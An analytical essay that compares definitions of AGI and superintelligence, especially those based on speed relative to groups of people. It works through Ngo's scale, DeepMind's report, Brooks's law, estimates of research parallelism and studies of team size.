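# Defining superintelligence by speed relative to groups of humans, and how this differs from definitions of AGI by generality or independence

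## What the definitions are about and what they are for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human ability across most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI far beyond human ability. Both definitions are imprecise. "Roughly human" could refer to the median adult or to the best specialist in each field, and "beyond human ability" could mean beyond any single person or beyond a whole company or scientific discipline.

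Authors fill these gaps in different ways. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts AGI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines ASI as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything people do, and does so in, say, a tenth of the time. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes "weak" AGI, at about the average human level, from "full" AGI, which does roughly all human intellectual work, unaided, at expert level or better. A system that matched the median person across cognitive tasks would therefore count as AGI under the first report's definition but only as weak AGI under the second's.

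The term AGI started out as a book title, not a threshold, according to 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese technology site's essay on why people still hesitate to call OpenAI's GPT-6 AGI. By about 2000, people were applying "artificial intelligence" to both chess programs and spam filters. In 2001, some researchers who wanted to return to the original goal of building a machine with the whole of human intelligence were planning a book and could not agree on a title. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". A physicist, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in 1997, but hardly anyone had noticed. Vagueness does no harm in a book title, but since then, as Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a term once confined to technical papers has drifted in meaning, and companies have based contracts and announcements on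 it.

### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

Superintelligence is the older idea. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever (quoted in Vinge, 1993, *Technological Singularity*). A common starting point today is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in ..." (quoted in Erler and Müller, 2025, *AI as IA*). This definition excludes systems that surpass people in only a few domains. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and AlphaZero plays Go, chess and shogi better than any person, but Erler and Müller class both as only "domain-specific" superintelligences.

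Bostrom also distinguishes three possible forms of superintelligence, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, like a competent engineer who gets through a year of calculations in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that divide up the work, such as a million copies of that engineer, each designing a different part of the same aircraft. A quality superintelligence can do things that people in practice cannot do, however long they take, much as a chimpanzee cannot follow a proof.

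Vinge had drawn part of this distinction two decades earlier. He called mere fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the interesting kind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. The example somewhat understates the value of speed, because a dog lacks the abilities that science needs. A sped-up engineer would already have them, and competent people get plenty of engineering done by putting in the hours. But Vinge is right that more time is not enough for some tasks.

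Bostrom has changed his position on whether a group can be a superintelligence. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, asked for an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and ruled out companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they are not intellects and that they do many things worse than a single brain does. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 definition of collective superintelligence includes a system made of many smaller minds, provided that it performs well enough. The change matters for AI because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model side by side. It is debatable whether those copies together could count as a superintelligence under the 1998 wording, but they clearly could under the later one.

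### Why "faster than a group" mixes speed with numbers

A definition that compares an AI with a group of people combines categories that Bostrom's scheme separates. An AI can outpace a team of ten because it thinks faster or because more copies of it are running, and these advantages have different effects. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a person who ran at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

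A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a job would take one person 1,000 hours, and teams lose no time in meetings. In one version, the job can be divided completely among workers. In the other, 400 of the hours are steps that must be done in sequence, so extra workers can share only the remaining 600.

| Hours to finish | Ten people | One AI thinking three times as fast | Thirty AI copies at human speed |
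|---|---|---|---|
| Job divides completely | 100 | 333 | 33 |
| 400 hours must run in sequence | 460 | 333 | 420 |

The speed factor summarizes such a race. It is the time the human group needs divided by the time the AI needs to produce the same result at the same quality. The single fast AI has a speed factor of 0.3 on the divisible job and about 1.4 on the other, so it is slower than the team on the first and faster on the second. The thirty copies have a speed factor of 3 on the divisible job and about 1.1 on the other. A claim that either system is "faster than ten people" therefore has to specify the job.

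The performance of a human group also depends on both its members' abilities and how well it is organized. *Superintelligence 5* notes that companies, governments and academic fields seem slow compared with the people in them. An AI might beat a large organization partly because the organization is inefficient, and anyone defining superintelligence this way has to decide whether such a win counts.

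The speed ratio does not measure quality. If no team of humans would ever finish a task, the human time has no finite value, so there is no speed factor to report. *Keep the Future Human* defines superintelligence by such tasks, intellectual feats that no human or collection of humans can perform. A speed-based definition needs a separate rule to count them.

### Speed, breadth and independence

Most definitions of advanced AI are based on speed, breadth or independence, or on some combination of these. Under a speed-based definition, an AI qualifies if it finishes given work sooner than a stated group of people would. Breadth-based definitions, which include most frameworks for AGI, depend on how wide a range of tasks the AI can do at a stated human level. Independence-based definitions depend on whether AI could keep itself going, including its power stations and chip factories, without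 people, or could become able to do so.

Published definitions often combine these criteria. Genewein and colleagues define ASI by breadth and add a speed requirement. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Autonomy in this sense is a weaker condition than independence, because a program can do a job without supervision and still rely on people for its electricity and hardware.

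The families of definitions can also classify a single system differently. Suppose an AI can design in a month a chip that would take a thousand engineers a year, but it cannot manage a small office and relies on people to maintain its data center. It meets a speed-based definition for chip design, but not definitions based on generality or independence. Researchers call this unevenness jagged ability, and existing systems show it. An essay on 虎嗅网 credits GPT-6 with mathematical proofs that a computer can check. It also describes a San Francisco shop run entirely by an AI, which fell behind on the rent, granted leave without much thought, and lost $62,000 in four months.

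### What people do with a definition

Forecasters need an event that people can recognise once it has happened. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so he also gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He was less exact about the event itself, so anyone scoring the prediction in 2031 will first have to settle what he meant by greater-than-human intelligence.

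One remedy is to define the event by its effects. AISafety.info, an introductory reference site, gives Holden Karnofsky's definition of "transformative AI" as AI with at least as big an impact as the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. This definition suits a forecaster who cares about consequences and can wait for them, but it is of little use to a regulator, who would learn that AI had met it only after the economic upheaval.

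Researchers can often work with much less precise definitions. Genewein and colleagues discuss how AI might get from AGI to ASI, and for that they only need the two to be far apart. They use the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. Intelligence is a continuum on this measure, so they see no need to fix exactly where AGI or ASI begins. This is a fair defence of coarse wording in a research report, but it would be a poor one in a contract.

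OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft show why. Their agreement once contained a provision that AGI would trigger, and according to 虎嗅网 a fixed term has since replaced it. The companies can agree more easily on when a fixed term ends than on whether AGI has been achieved. At a press briefing on September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era. When one of them asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the word no longer had any bearing on the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept, a matter of the company's mission.

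Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of the people who claim to be building it, and that the term helps them avoid accountability. Even if this does not explain every definition, it supports a practical point. When money or legal duties depend on a definition, a party with a stake in the outcome should not be able to determine it by choosing how to interpret the wording.

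*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends that public policy do without the term "AGI". It argues that AI abilities arrive at different times, so there is no clear finish line, and governments would do better to watch for specific dangers: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It adds that an AI could threaten national security and still not qualify as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. This argument is persuasive about AGI, but it applies at least as strongly to "superintelligence", which the paper finds a more useful term and explains as vast superiority over humans at virtually all tasks. Legislators who want to act before the damage is done need a threshold that a dangerous system crosses early, and a system would meet this definition very late.

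### What makes a definition operational

A definition is operational when two people who apply it to the same system reach the same verdict, even if they would prefer different ones. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 lacked such a definition. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's announcement with the views of Australian specialists, but the two sides shared no definition against which either could check the claim.

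People who define AGI differently can keep disagreeing about whether it has arrived, whatever a system does, so their disagreement doesn't show that it hasn't. 虎嗅网 treats the dispute as evidence that AGI has not arrived, reasoning that the argument would stop once a system really was AGI. But the same essay lists four incompatible definitions, based on economic value (OpenAI), learning efficiency (the researcher François Chollet), a cognitive profile (DeepMind) and faster research (Anthropic).

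Naming a test helps, but whether a model meets the definition can still depend on how the test is run. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% when the testers connected it through their standard software, and 99.9% through an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Astra would therefore meet a definition of "at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3" with the adapter but not with the standard software. The required reliability matters as much. 虎嗅网 reports that the length of work GPT-6 could carry out alone fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%.

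Judged this way, the best-known definitions do badly. "Most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter could mean most occupations, most hours or most wages, with or without physical labour, and "outperform" could mean better, cheaper or faster. Bostrom's 2014 definition uses the vague terms "greatly" and "virtually all", and it doesn't say which humans he means, though his 1998 definition specified the best brains. An author can fix each of these definitions by specifying the tasks, the humans used for comparison and their tools, the required margin, the test conditions, and who judges the result.

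An operational definition can still be a bad one. "Scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software" is clearly operational, but a government could learn almost nothing from it about whether a system can outperform a laboratory at research. A definition can also be exact but impractical to apply. For example, nobody is going to pay a thousand engineers to work for ten years to find out whether an AI would have beaten them. This problem is acute for speed-based definitions, because one term of the ratio is the performance of a group of people who, in most of the interesting cases, have never done the work.

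## Write down the comparison between an AI and a group of people

Estimating how long a group of people would have needed for a piece of work requires first writing down who is in the group, how long they have, what tools they use, and what the AI must do to win. Published definitions give only some of these details, and several mention time without requiring the AI to be fast.

### Wordings that rest on speed alone

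*Speed superintelligence*, an entry in an online reference wiki, compares Bostrom's speed superintelligence with one typical human mind rather than a group, and gives no number for "much faster".

Speed alone could still be enough for an AI to beat some groups. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a fast mind should do at least as well as a comparable collection of slower ones, because it doesn't have to split up the task or spend effort on communication. The same notes allow for an exception, since groups often combine different kinds of knowledge. An AI that worked exactly like a typical adult at 50 times the speed could replace 50 typical adults. To replace a team that included a chemist and a statistician, it would first have to learn both subjects. Five years of study would take it about five weeks, but it could never master material that was beyond a typical adult.

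The wordings that compare an AI's speed with that of a whole field come from AI companies' safety policies and cover only AI research. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which is a speed factor of 2. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve or doubling the productivity of researchers. If researchers became twice as productive but had no more computer chips for their experiments, overall progress might speed up by much less than a factor of two. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1.

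OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also covers AI that improves AI. A critical post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, quotes the framework's highest threshold. A system reaches it either by being a superhuman research scientist or by causing a "generational" improvement in models, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The framework gives four weeks as an example, which implies that such an improvement took about twenty weeks in 2024.

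The post objects that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how to tell when two improvements are equivalent. This gap is serious because a company could reach or avoid a factor of five by choosing what to call a generation. But both companies' thresholds compare the AI with what a group of people actually did, so nobody has to imagine how the group would have done. This is a big advantage over most definitions of superintelligence.

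Speed can also mean how quickly a system learns. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want the field to replace AGI with a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do, and that can fill gaps where people are incapable. They argue that a definition based on learning has a clear metric, the speed of adaptation to new tasks, while one based on performance needs an ever-growing set of benchmarks. But their definition sets no time limit, so an AI that took a decade to learn surgery and then outdid every surgeon would still qualify.

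### Ngo's scale puts the clock on the people

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a scale that uses time differently. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) calls a system a t-AGI if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A 1-second AGI has to beat experts at judging whether a sentence is grammatical, a 1-hour AGI at sitting exams or diagnosing patients, and a 1-month AGI at founding a startup or writing an operating system. Ngo writes that a 1-year AGI would have to beat people at basically everything.

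The definition uses "most" twice, so a system must beat more than half of experts on more than half of tasks. A system with uneven ability can still have a single score, the longest t at which it meets both thresholds. But the score depends on the list of tasks, which Ngo doesn't supply. A list with a lot of programming could give the same system a much higher t than a list with a lot of event planning.

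Ngo expected that the first AI to reach 100t would be far better than any human at tasks that take only time t. Comparing it with a single expert on those tasks would then be uninformative, so he extended the scale to groups. A (t,n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on tasks for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would beat all of humanity working together for a year.

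The extension sharply raises the standard even when the group is only one person. A t-AGI has to beat most experts, while a (t,1)-AGI has to beat any one person, including the best in the world. Someone who wants a definition based on teams of ten has to decide whether the AI must beat typical teams or the best team anyone could assemble.

#### The AI's own time

Ngo sets aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long. He suggests the principled measure would be the fraction of the world's computing power the AI needs. He expects this to matter little, because an AI that can do a task will almost always need only a negligible fraction.

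In the comments, one person argued that the physicist Edward Witten could give one-second answers to questions in string theory that were far beyond any AI of the time. Ngo replied that an AI could also pose a question that no human could answer in one second. The commenter thought the time limit was cheating, since the AI couldn't answer the string theory questions however long it had. But the limit was essential to Ngo's comparison, which was between what AIs can do in any amount of time and what humans can do in a bounded amount.

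The scale uses units of time but doesn't measure how fast the AI works. An AI that took five years to beat what humanity could do in one year would still be a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. If it took five years just to match that result, its speed factor would be 0.2.

His argument about computing power doesn't settle this, because a task can use very little computation and still take a long time. An AI running a five-year clinical trial would mostly be waiting for patients. Another commenter suggested adding two numbers to the scale, the electrical power the AI uses and the hours it runs. The hours would let us calculate the AI's speed relative to the group. If a group's year of work takes an AI 876 hours at the same quality, the speed factor is 10.

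#### When the human clock starts, and when it stops

Witten's one-second answer draws on decades of study, so it is also unclear how much time he has had. The commenter proposed that the human should start out knowing only things that appear several times on the internet. Ngo preferred to handle the problem through the choice of task. Spending a month designing a new kind of laser sensor is a one-month task, so quizzing the designer about that sensor afterwards would be an unfair one-second task. His approach seems right for a test of short tasks, but a definition based on groups of experts still has to specify what they know at the start, since their training may have taken longer than the project.

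Ngo stops at one year because people can almost always break longer projects, even the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, into parts that don't require knowing the whole context. One commenter disagreed, arguing that learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes longer than a year. If Ngo is right, giving the people ten years instead of one makes little difference to who wins. Otherwise, an AI could beat every one-year effort and still lose to a team that has spent a decade building its understanding of one problem.

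The definition also leaves open what it means for 8 billion people to work together. A commenter pointed out that they can't in practice. If the definition is based on how the crowd would actually perform, an AI might beat 8 billion badly organized people but lose to the best fifty of them, which is clearly not what Ngo intends.

### DeepMind's research field with 2010 technology

Genewein and colleagues measure a "collective" by the best result that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size. Adding people can therefore never make the group easier to beat, because the extra people don't have to take part.

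Their basic definition of ASI requires only better results than such a group on virtually all tasks. In a later remark, they specify that the AI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and "cultural artifacts" (such as textbooks) available in 2010. It should also do the same tasks in less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

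Genewein and colleagues compare ASI to a large group of people because one ASI might consist of millions of copies interacting with the world in parallel. They didn't want to decide whether that is an individual or a collective, so they set a standard high enough to count as superhuman either way. The group is tens of thousands of people, roughly the size of a whole specialized research field or a large corporation.

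The 2010 cutoff fixes the standard of "better than humans", which would otherwise rise as people's tools and education improve. In the extreme case, a group of humans could match an ASI on any task by building an ASI and asking it to do the work. A group with 2010 technology and ten years couldn't do this. The world's AI researchers started from 2010 technology and had nothing close to ASI by 2020, which supports this assumption. The assumption would be less safe if the group had thirty years, so the length of the project and the date of the tools have to be chosen together.

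Genewein and colleagues give no such reason for the factor of 10, and the word "say" suggests that they mean it as an illustration. They could have written 3 or 30 without changing the rest of the remark. The report's summary is even looser. It describes thousands of experts working for years, but it sets no cutoff date and doesn't require the AI to be faster.

Another difficulty, which the remark doesn't address, is that a modern AI has learned about discoveries made after the 2010 cutoff. If the task were to find a cheap and precise way to edit genes, the human group would have to invent CRISPR gene editing, which researchers first published in 2012, while the AI could recall it. A fair comparison needs either problems that nobody had solved when the AI's training ended or an AI trained only on material from before the cutoff.

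DeepMind's group provides far less total effort than Ngo's. Tens of thousands of people working for ten years provide between 100,000 and a million person-years, while humanity provides 8 billion in a single year. But DeepMind's standard isn't necessarily easier to meet. Some work, such as following patients for eight years after an operation, can be done in a decade but not in a year, however many people help.

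### Aguirre's fast AGIs and Chojecki's expert ensembles

Ngo describes the people and leaves the AI's resources open, but the physicist Anthony Aguirre specifies those resources. His "bare baseline" for superintelligence, in Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, is a large number of AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed with enormous memory and excellent coordination. He doesn't say how many people they should be able to outperform, or at which tasks.

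A speed factor depends on when the finished work arrives, so it can differ from thinking speed, which is how fast a system produces steps of reasoning. For example, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person might finish a project only slightly sooner if it spends most of that project waiting for laboratory results.

Aguirre also gives a formal definition, in which superintelligence far surpasses human capabilities in all domains and outperforms collective human expertise. It can do so through generality, quality, speed "and/or other measures", so speed isn't required. This definition suits an essay for the general public, but two people could apply it to the same system and disagree because one looked at speed and the other at quality.

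The word "AGI" can also imply an unstated comparison with a group. Aguirre describes his "full" AGI as having the kind of intelligence that a large group of top experts would have if combined. Some AI safety writers go further and reserve "AGI" for AI that could do what has taken whole societies a very long time, such as inventing language and science from scratch and developing them into microchips and space travel. If these writers say AGI is ten years away, they mean something very different from what DeepMind would mean, since DeepMind's AGI matches the median person.

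Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to make the comparison with groups measurable. The scale has levels from AAI-0, for fixed automation, to AAI-5, for superintelligence. To reach AAI-5, an AI must outperform "expert ensembles" in every family of tasks on a test, under the same infrastructure and price limits, as well as passing five other requirements on matters such as self-improvement and cost. For each family, Chojecki calculates a standardized margin:

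m = (AI's average quality − experts' average quality) ÷ (standard deviation of the task-by-task differences ÷ √number of tasks)

The AI passes if m reaches a threshold fixed in advance, such as 2. But m measures how confident the tester can be that the AI is better, not how much better it is. Suppose the AI averages 0.81 and the experts 0.80, and the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 25 tasks, m is 0.5 and the AI fails. With 400 tasks, m is 2 and the same AI passes, with a lead of one percentage point. Most people would want a bigger lead before calling an AI superintelligent. A drafter could fix this by requiring a minimum difference in quality as well as statistical significance.

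The criterion also doesn't specify the size of the ensemble or how much time it has, and it allows the best existing automated system to take the place of the people. Another requirement, "economic throughput", measures tasks per dollar rather than speed. Chojecki defines it as tasks completed per hour at the required quality, divided by cost per hour, so the hours cancel. A system that completes ten tasks in an hour for $100 gets the same score as one that completes one task in an hour for $10.

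### A template with six blanks

The details that these authors supply or omit fit into one sentence:

*On [tasks], the AI produces results that meet [quality bar] when compared with the work of [group size] people using [human tools] for [group time], and it reaches the group's own standard [speed factor] times as fast as the group does.*

| Blank | Ngo's superintelligence | Genewein and colleagues' detailed version |
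|---|---|---|
| Group size | 8 billion people | Tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts |
| Group time | 1 year | 10 years |
| Human tools | Not stated | Technology and cultural artifacts of 2010 |
| Tasks | Most cognitive tasks | Virtually all human tasks, one problem at a time |
| Quality bar | Beats the group | Reliably outperforms the group |
| Speed factor | None | 10 or more |

The cell for human tools is empty in Ngo's column. This matters because if humanity can use whatever exists during its year, it can use the AI under test, and no AI can beat a group that can submit that AI's own answer. A drafter who adopts his numbers has to add at least a rule that the people work without that AI, and probably a cutoff date too.

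DeepMind's column has an entry in every row, but some entries are ambiguous. "Reliably" could mean nine times out of ten or 99 times out of 100, and "outperforms" has no minimum margin. The speed factor can also be read in two ways. Either the AI must surpass the group's ten-year result within one year, or it must match that result within one year and can take longer to surpass it. An AI that matched the result after one year and surpassed it in the third would pass only on the second reading. The template uses the second reading because the speed factor is then a ratio of times for equally good work, and the quality bar covers any extra quality.

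Filling in the last two blanks for every wording shows which ones actually require speed.

| Wording | Must the AI be faster? | Must its results be better? |
|---|---|---|
| *Speed superintelligence* | Yes, "much" faster than one person | No |
| Anthropic's AI research threshold | Yes, 2 times | No |
| OpenAI's threshold, by the "generational" route | Yes, 5 times | No |
| Ngo's (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI | No | Yes |
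| Genewein and colleagues, basic definition | No | Yes |
| Genewein and colleagues, detailed version | Yes, 10 times or more | Yes |
| Aguirre's superintelligence | Only if it doesn't win in another way | Only if it doesn't win in another way |
| Chojecki's AAI-5 | No | Yes, by a statistically significant margin |

Suppose a group of 30,000 experts would need ten years to design a good fusion power plant. One AI produces a clearly better design after fifteen years. Another produces a design as good as the experts' after one year but can't improve on it. If the same pattern held for all other tasks, the slow AI would meet DeepMind's basic definition but not the detailed version. The fast AI would meet neither, because its results would only be as good as the group's, though most people would probably find it more startling.

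Whether a faster AI also produces better results depends on the work. When results accumulate, as in screening chemicals for new drugs, an AI ten times as fast as a group of people can test ten times as many chemicals in a decade and will probably find better drugs. When a question has one correct answer, such as whether a conjecture is true, a faster AI gets the same answer sooner, and only a definition with a speed factor will count the AI as having outperformed the group.

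## Choose the human group and estimate how fast it works

A speed factor depends on how long the human group would take, which we can't work out from the group's size alone. Ten thousand experts don't finish a project 10,000 times as fast as one expert. Their speed depends on how well the work divides, how well they coordinate and how often they duplicate work. Different assumptions about these things can change how fast the AI has to be by a factor of 100.

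### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who had managed a large software project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that twelve people can do in one month what one person does in twelve only if they can divide the job completely and never need to communicate, as in reaping wheat or picking cotton. Managers estimate other jobs in man-months too, but in most of them some steps have to wait for earlier ones, and people spend time training newcomers and keeping one another informed. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for ten people and almost 50 million for 10,000.

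In his worked example, three people start a job that should take 12 man-months, so they expect to finish in four months. The first quarter of the work takes them two months instead of one. Nine man-months of work remain, and the manager adds two people to try to meet the deadline. One of the original three spends a month training them, so only two people make progress that month. Five people then have one month to do at least seven man-months of work.

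On those figures alone, the team would finish after about 4.4 months instead of five. But redividing the job among five people also wastes some finished work and lengthens testing, so Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined. He summed this up as Brooks's law, "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", though he said he was "oversimplifying outrageously".

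The law is about people who join late, but a definition of superintelligence can assume that the whole group is there from the first day. That removes much of the training problem, though not the sequential steps or the communication. Large organizations avoid most of those 50 million conversations by splitting into departments, but then two departments may solve the same problem without knowing it.

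### The exponent λ

Duplication is especially wasteful in research. Two laboratories that make the same discovery produce little more than one would have, whereas two factories that make the same car produce two useful cars. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes". It happens, for example, when several companies race for the same patent.

Many models of economic growth that build on Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, represent this loss with an exponent, λ (lambda). *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this version for AI research:

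dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of AI algorithms and dA/dt is how fast it improves. F combines computing power K and human or AI labour L into a single amount of research effort. The constant θ sets the overall productivity of research, and φ determines how the existing stock of ideas affects the search for new ones. The exponent λ is at most 1, and lower values mean a bigger penalty for working in parallel. If only the number of researchers changes, and F is simply proportional to it, this reduces to:

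speed of N researchers = N^λ × speed of one researcher

Doubling the number of researchers doubles their speed if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The difference is much larger for large groups. Suppose one expert would need 1,000 years for a job, and a definition requires an AI to be ten times as fast as 10,000 such experts.

| λ | Group's speed compared with one expert | Group's time | AI's time limit | AI's speed compared with one expert |
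|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 times | 5 weeks | 4 days | 100,000 times |
| 0.75 | 1,000 times | 1 year | 5 weeks | 10,000 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10 years | 1 year | 1,000 times |

An AI that takes six months meets the definition if λ is 0.5 but takes far too long if λ is 1, even though the wording "ten times faster than 10,000 experts" is the same in every row.

### What the estimates can support

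Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined earlier estimates of λ and found an average of around 0.2. They found some evidence of publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured research effort by labour. A table in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates between 0.10 and 0.56, many of them based on patents.

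If λ were 0.2 at every scale, 10,000 researchers would be only 6.3 times as fast as one. This is very hard to believe, because one engineer working at six times normal speed could not replace the engineering staff of a large chipmaker.

The estimates are more believable as measures of how research output changes with research effort than as measures of how fast a group works. According to *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), studies typically measure research inputs by spending or the number of full-time researchers, and outputs by patents or productivity across the economy. They don't record how long a group took to finish a given project. They also mostly cover moderate changes in research effort, so we can't use them to predict what would happen if a single person replaced an entire field.

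λ could also fall as a group grows. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, compare imaginary AI companies of different sizes. Their assumptions are roughly equivalent to a λ of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees, and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. Multiplying the staff by five in the first case and by fifty in the second then gives about the same benefit, a threefold increase in speed. These figures are guesses, which they chose to allow generously for the difficulty of using so many people at once.

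Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that no constant exponent can hold for groups of every size. Today's engineers couldn't double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them joined, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Yet under the simple formula with a λ of 0.5, about 13 million experts could do in one day what would take one expert ten years. Trammell proposes that the tools available for dividing and coordinating research limit how much effort a project can absorb, and he notes that hardly anyone has studied where that limit is.

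The choice of λ matters much less if the drafter starts from a real group instead of a single expert. Suppose records show how fast a laboratory of 800 people worked, and the definition refers to a group of 10,000. The larger group has 12.5 times as many people, so it would be 3.5 times as fast as the laboratory if λ is 0.5 and 12.5 times as fast if λ is 1. These estimates differ by a factor of 3.5, which is still a lot of uncertainty, but estimates that start from a single expert would differ by a factor of 100.

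### What team size does to the results

Large groups might also produce different kinds of results from small ones. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), Wu, Wang and Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They used a disruption index based on citations:

disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

For a given paper, A is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its references. A high score suggests that the paper displaced earlier work, and a low score suggests that it developed that work further.

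A preprint of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), reports that as teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained in comparisons of the same scientists' work in teams of different sizes, so the pattern is unlikely to simply reflect what kind of scientist chooses to work alone.

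But the index has a flaw that affects large teams more. Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, point out that larger teams cite more references, which lowers a paper's score regardless of its findings. Suppose 40 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite both, and 50 cite only the references. The paper's score is 0.3. If it had the same findings but ten more references, and 15 of the 40 papers also cited one of those, while another 100 papers cited only the added references, its score would be zero.

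Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their reference lists were as long as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size. It also rose with team size on a new measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time. This measure was better at identifying prize-winning work and other recognized breakthroughs.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, had defended the original finding against earlier critics. They showed that small teams looked less disruptive over five years but more disruptive over ten or more, because their papers take longer to attract citations. This delay doesn't explain Huang and Xie's result, which held for periods from two years to thirty. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references changes what the index measures, but the new measure doesn't depend on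 deletion. The evidence now favours larger teams for scientific papers, but Huang and Xie's study doesn't cover patents or software.

These teams are much smaller than the groups in definitions of superintelligence. Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for comparable papers. Ten thousand scientists would make up about 1,500 teams of the prize-winning size, and their combined speed would depend heavily on how quickly the teams learned of one another's results. A definition should therefore specify whether its group is a single project or a field of separate teams.

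### Choose the members and how well they coordinate

Psychologists disagree about whether a group's performance depends mainly on its members or on how they work together. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) describes the best-known experiment, which Woolley and colleagues published in 2010. Woolley's team gave groups of three people five kinds of task, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one kind tended to do well on the others, and a single factor, "collective intelligence", accounted for 43% of the variation. This factor correlated only weakly with the members' average IQ (0.15) or highest IQ (0.19), but much more strongly with the group's performance on a separate, complex task (0.52). Groups scored higher when their members shared speaking turns more equally and were better at reading emotions from pictures of people's eyes.

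A later analysis of 22 studies by the same research programme, covering 1,356 groups, found almost the same figure, 44%. Other researchers have had less success confirming the idea. Bates and Gupta found that average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined results for 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between collective intelligence and performance on other group tasks, half the original figure. More than half of those groups came from studies that hadn't controlled for members' individual intelligence. The 2024 study found that two factors fitted better than one, but it had only 29 groups.

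This research affects what a definition has to specify, although it doesn't show how fast 10,000 chemists work. If Bates and Gupta are right, choosing the members largely determines the group's ability. If Woolley and colleagues are right, two groups with equally able members could perform very differently, so the definition also has to specify how the members work together.

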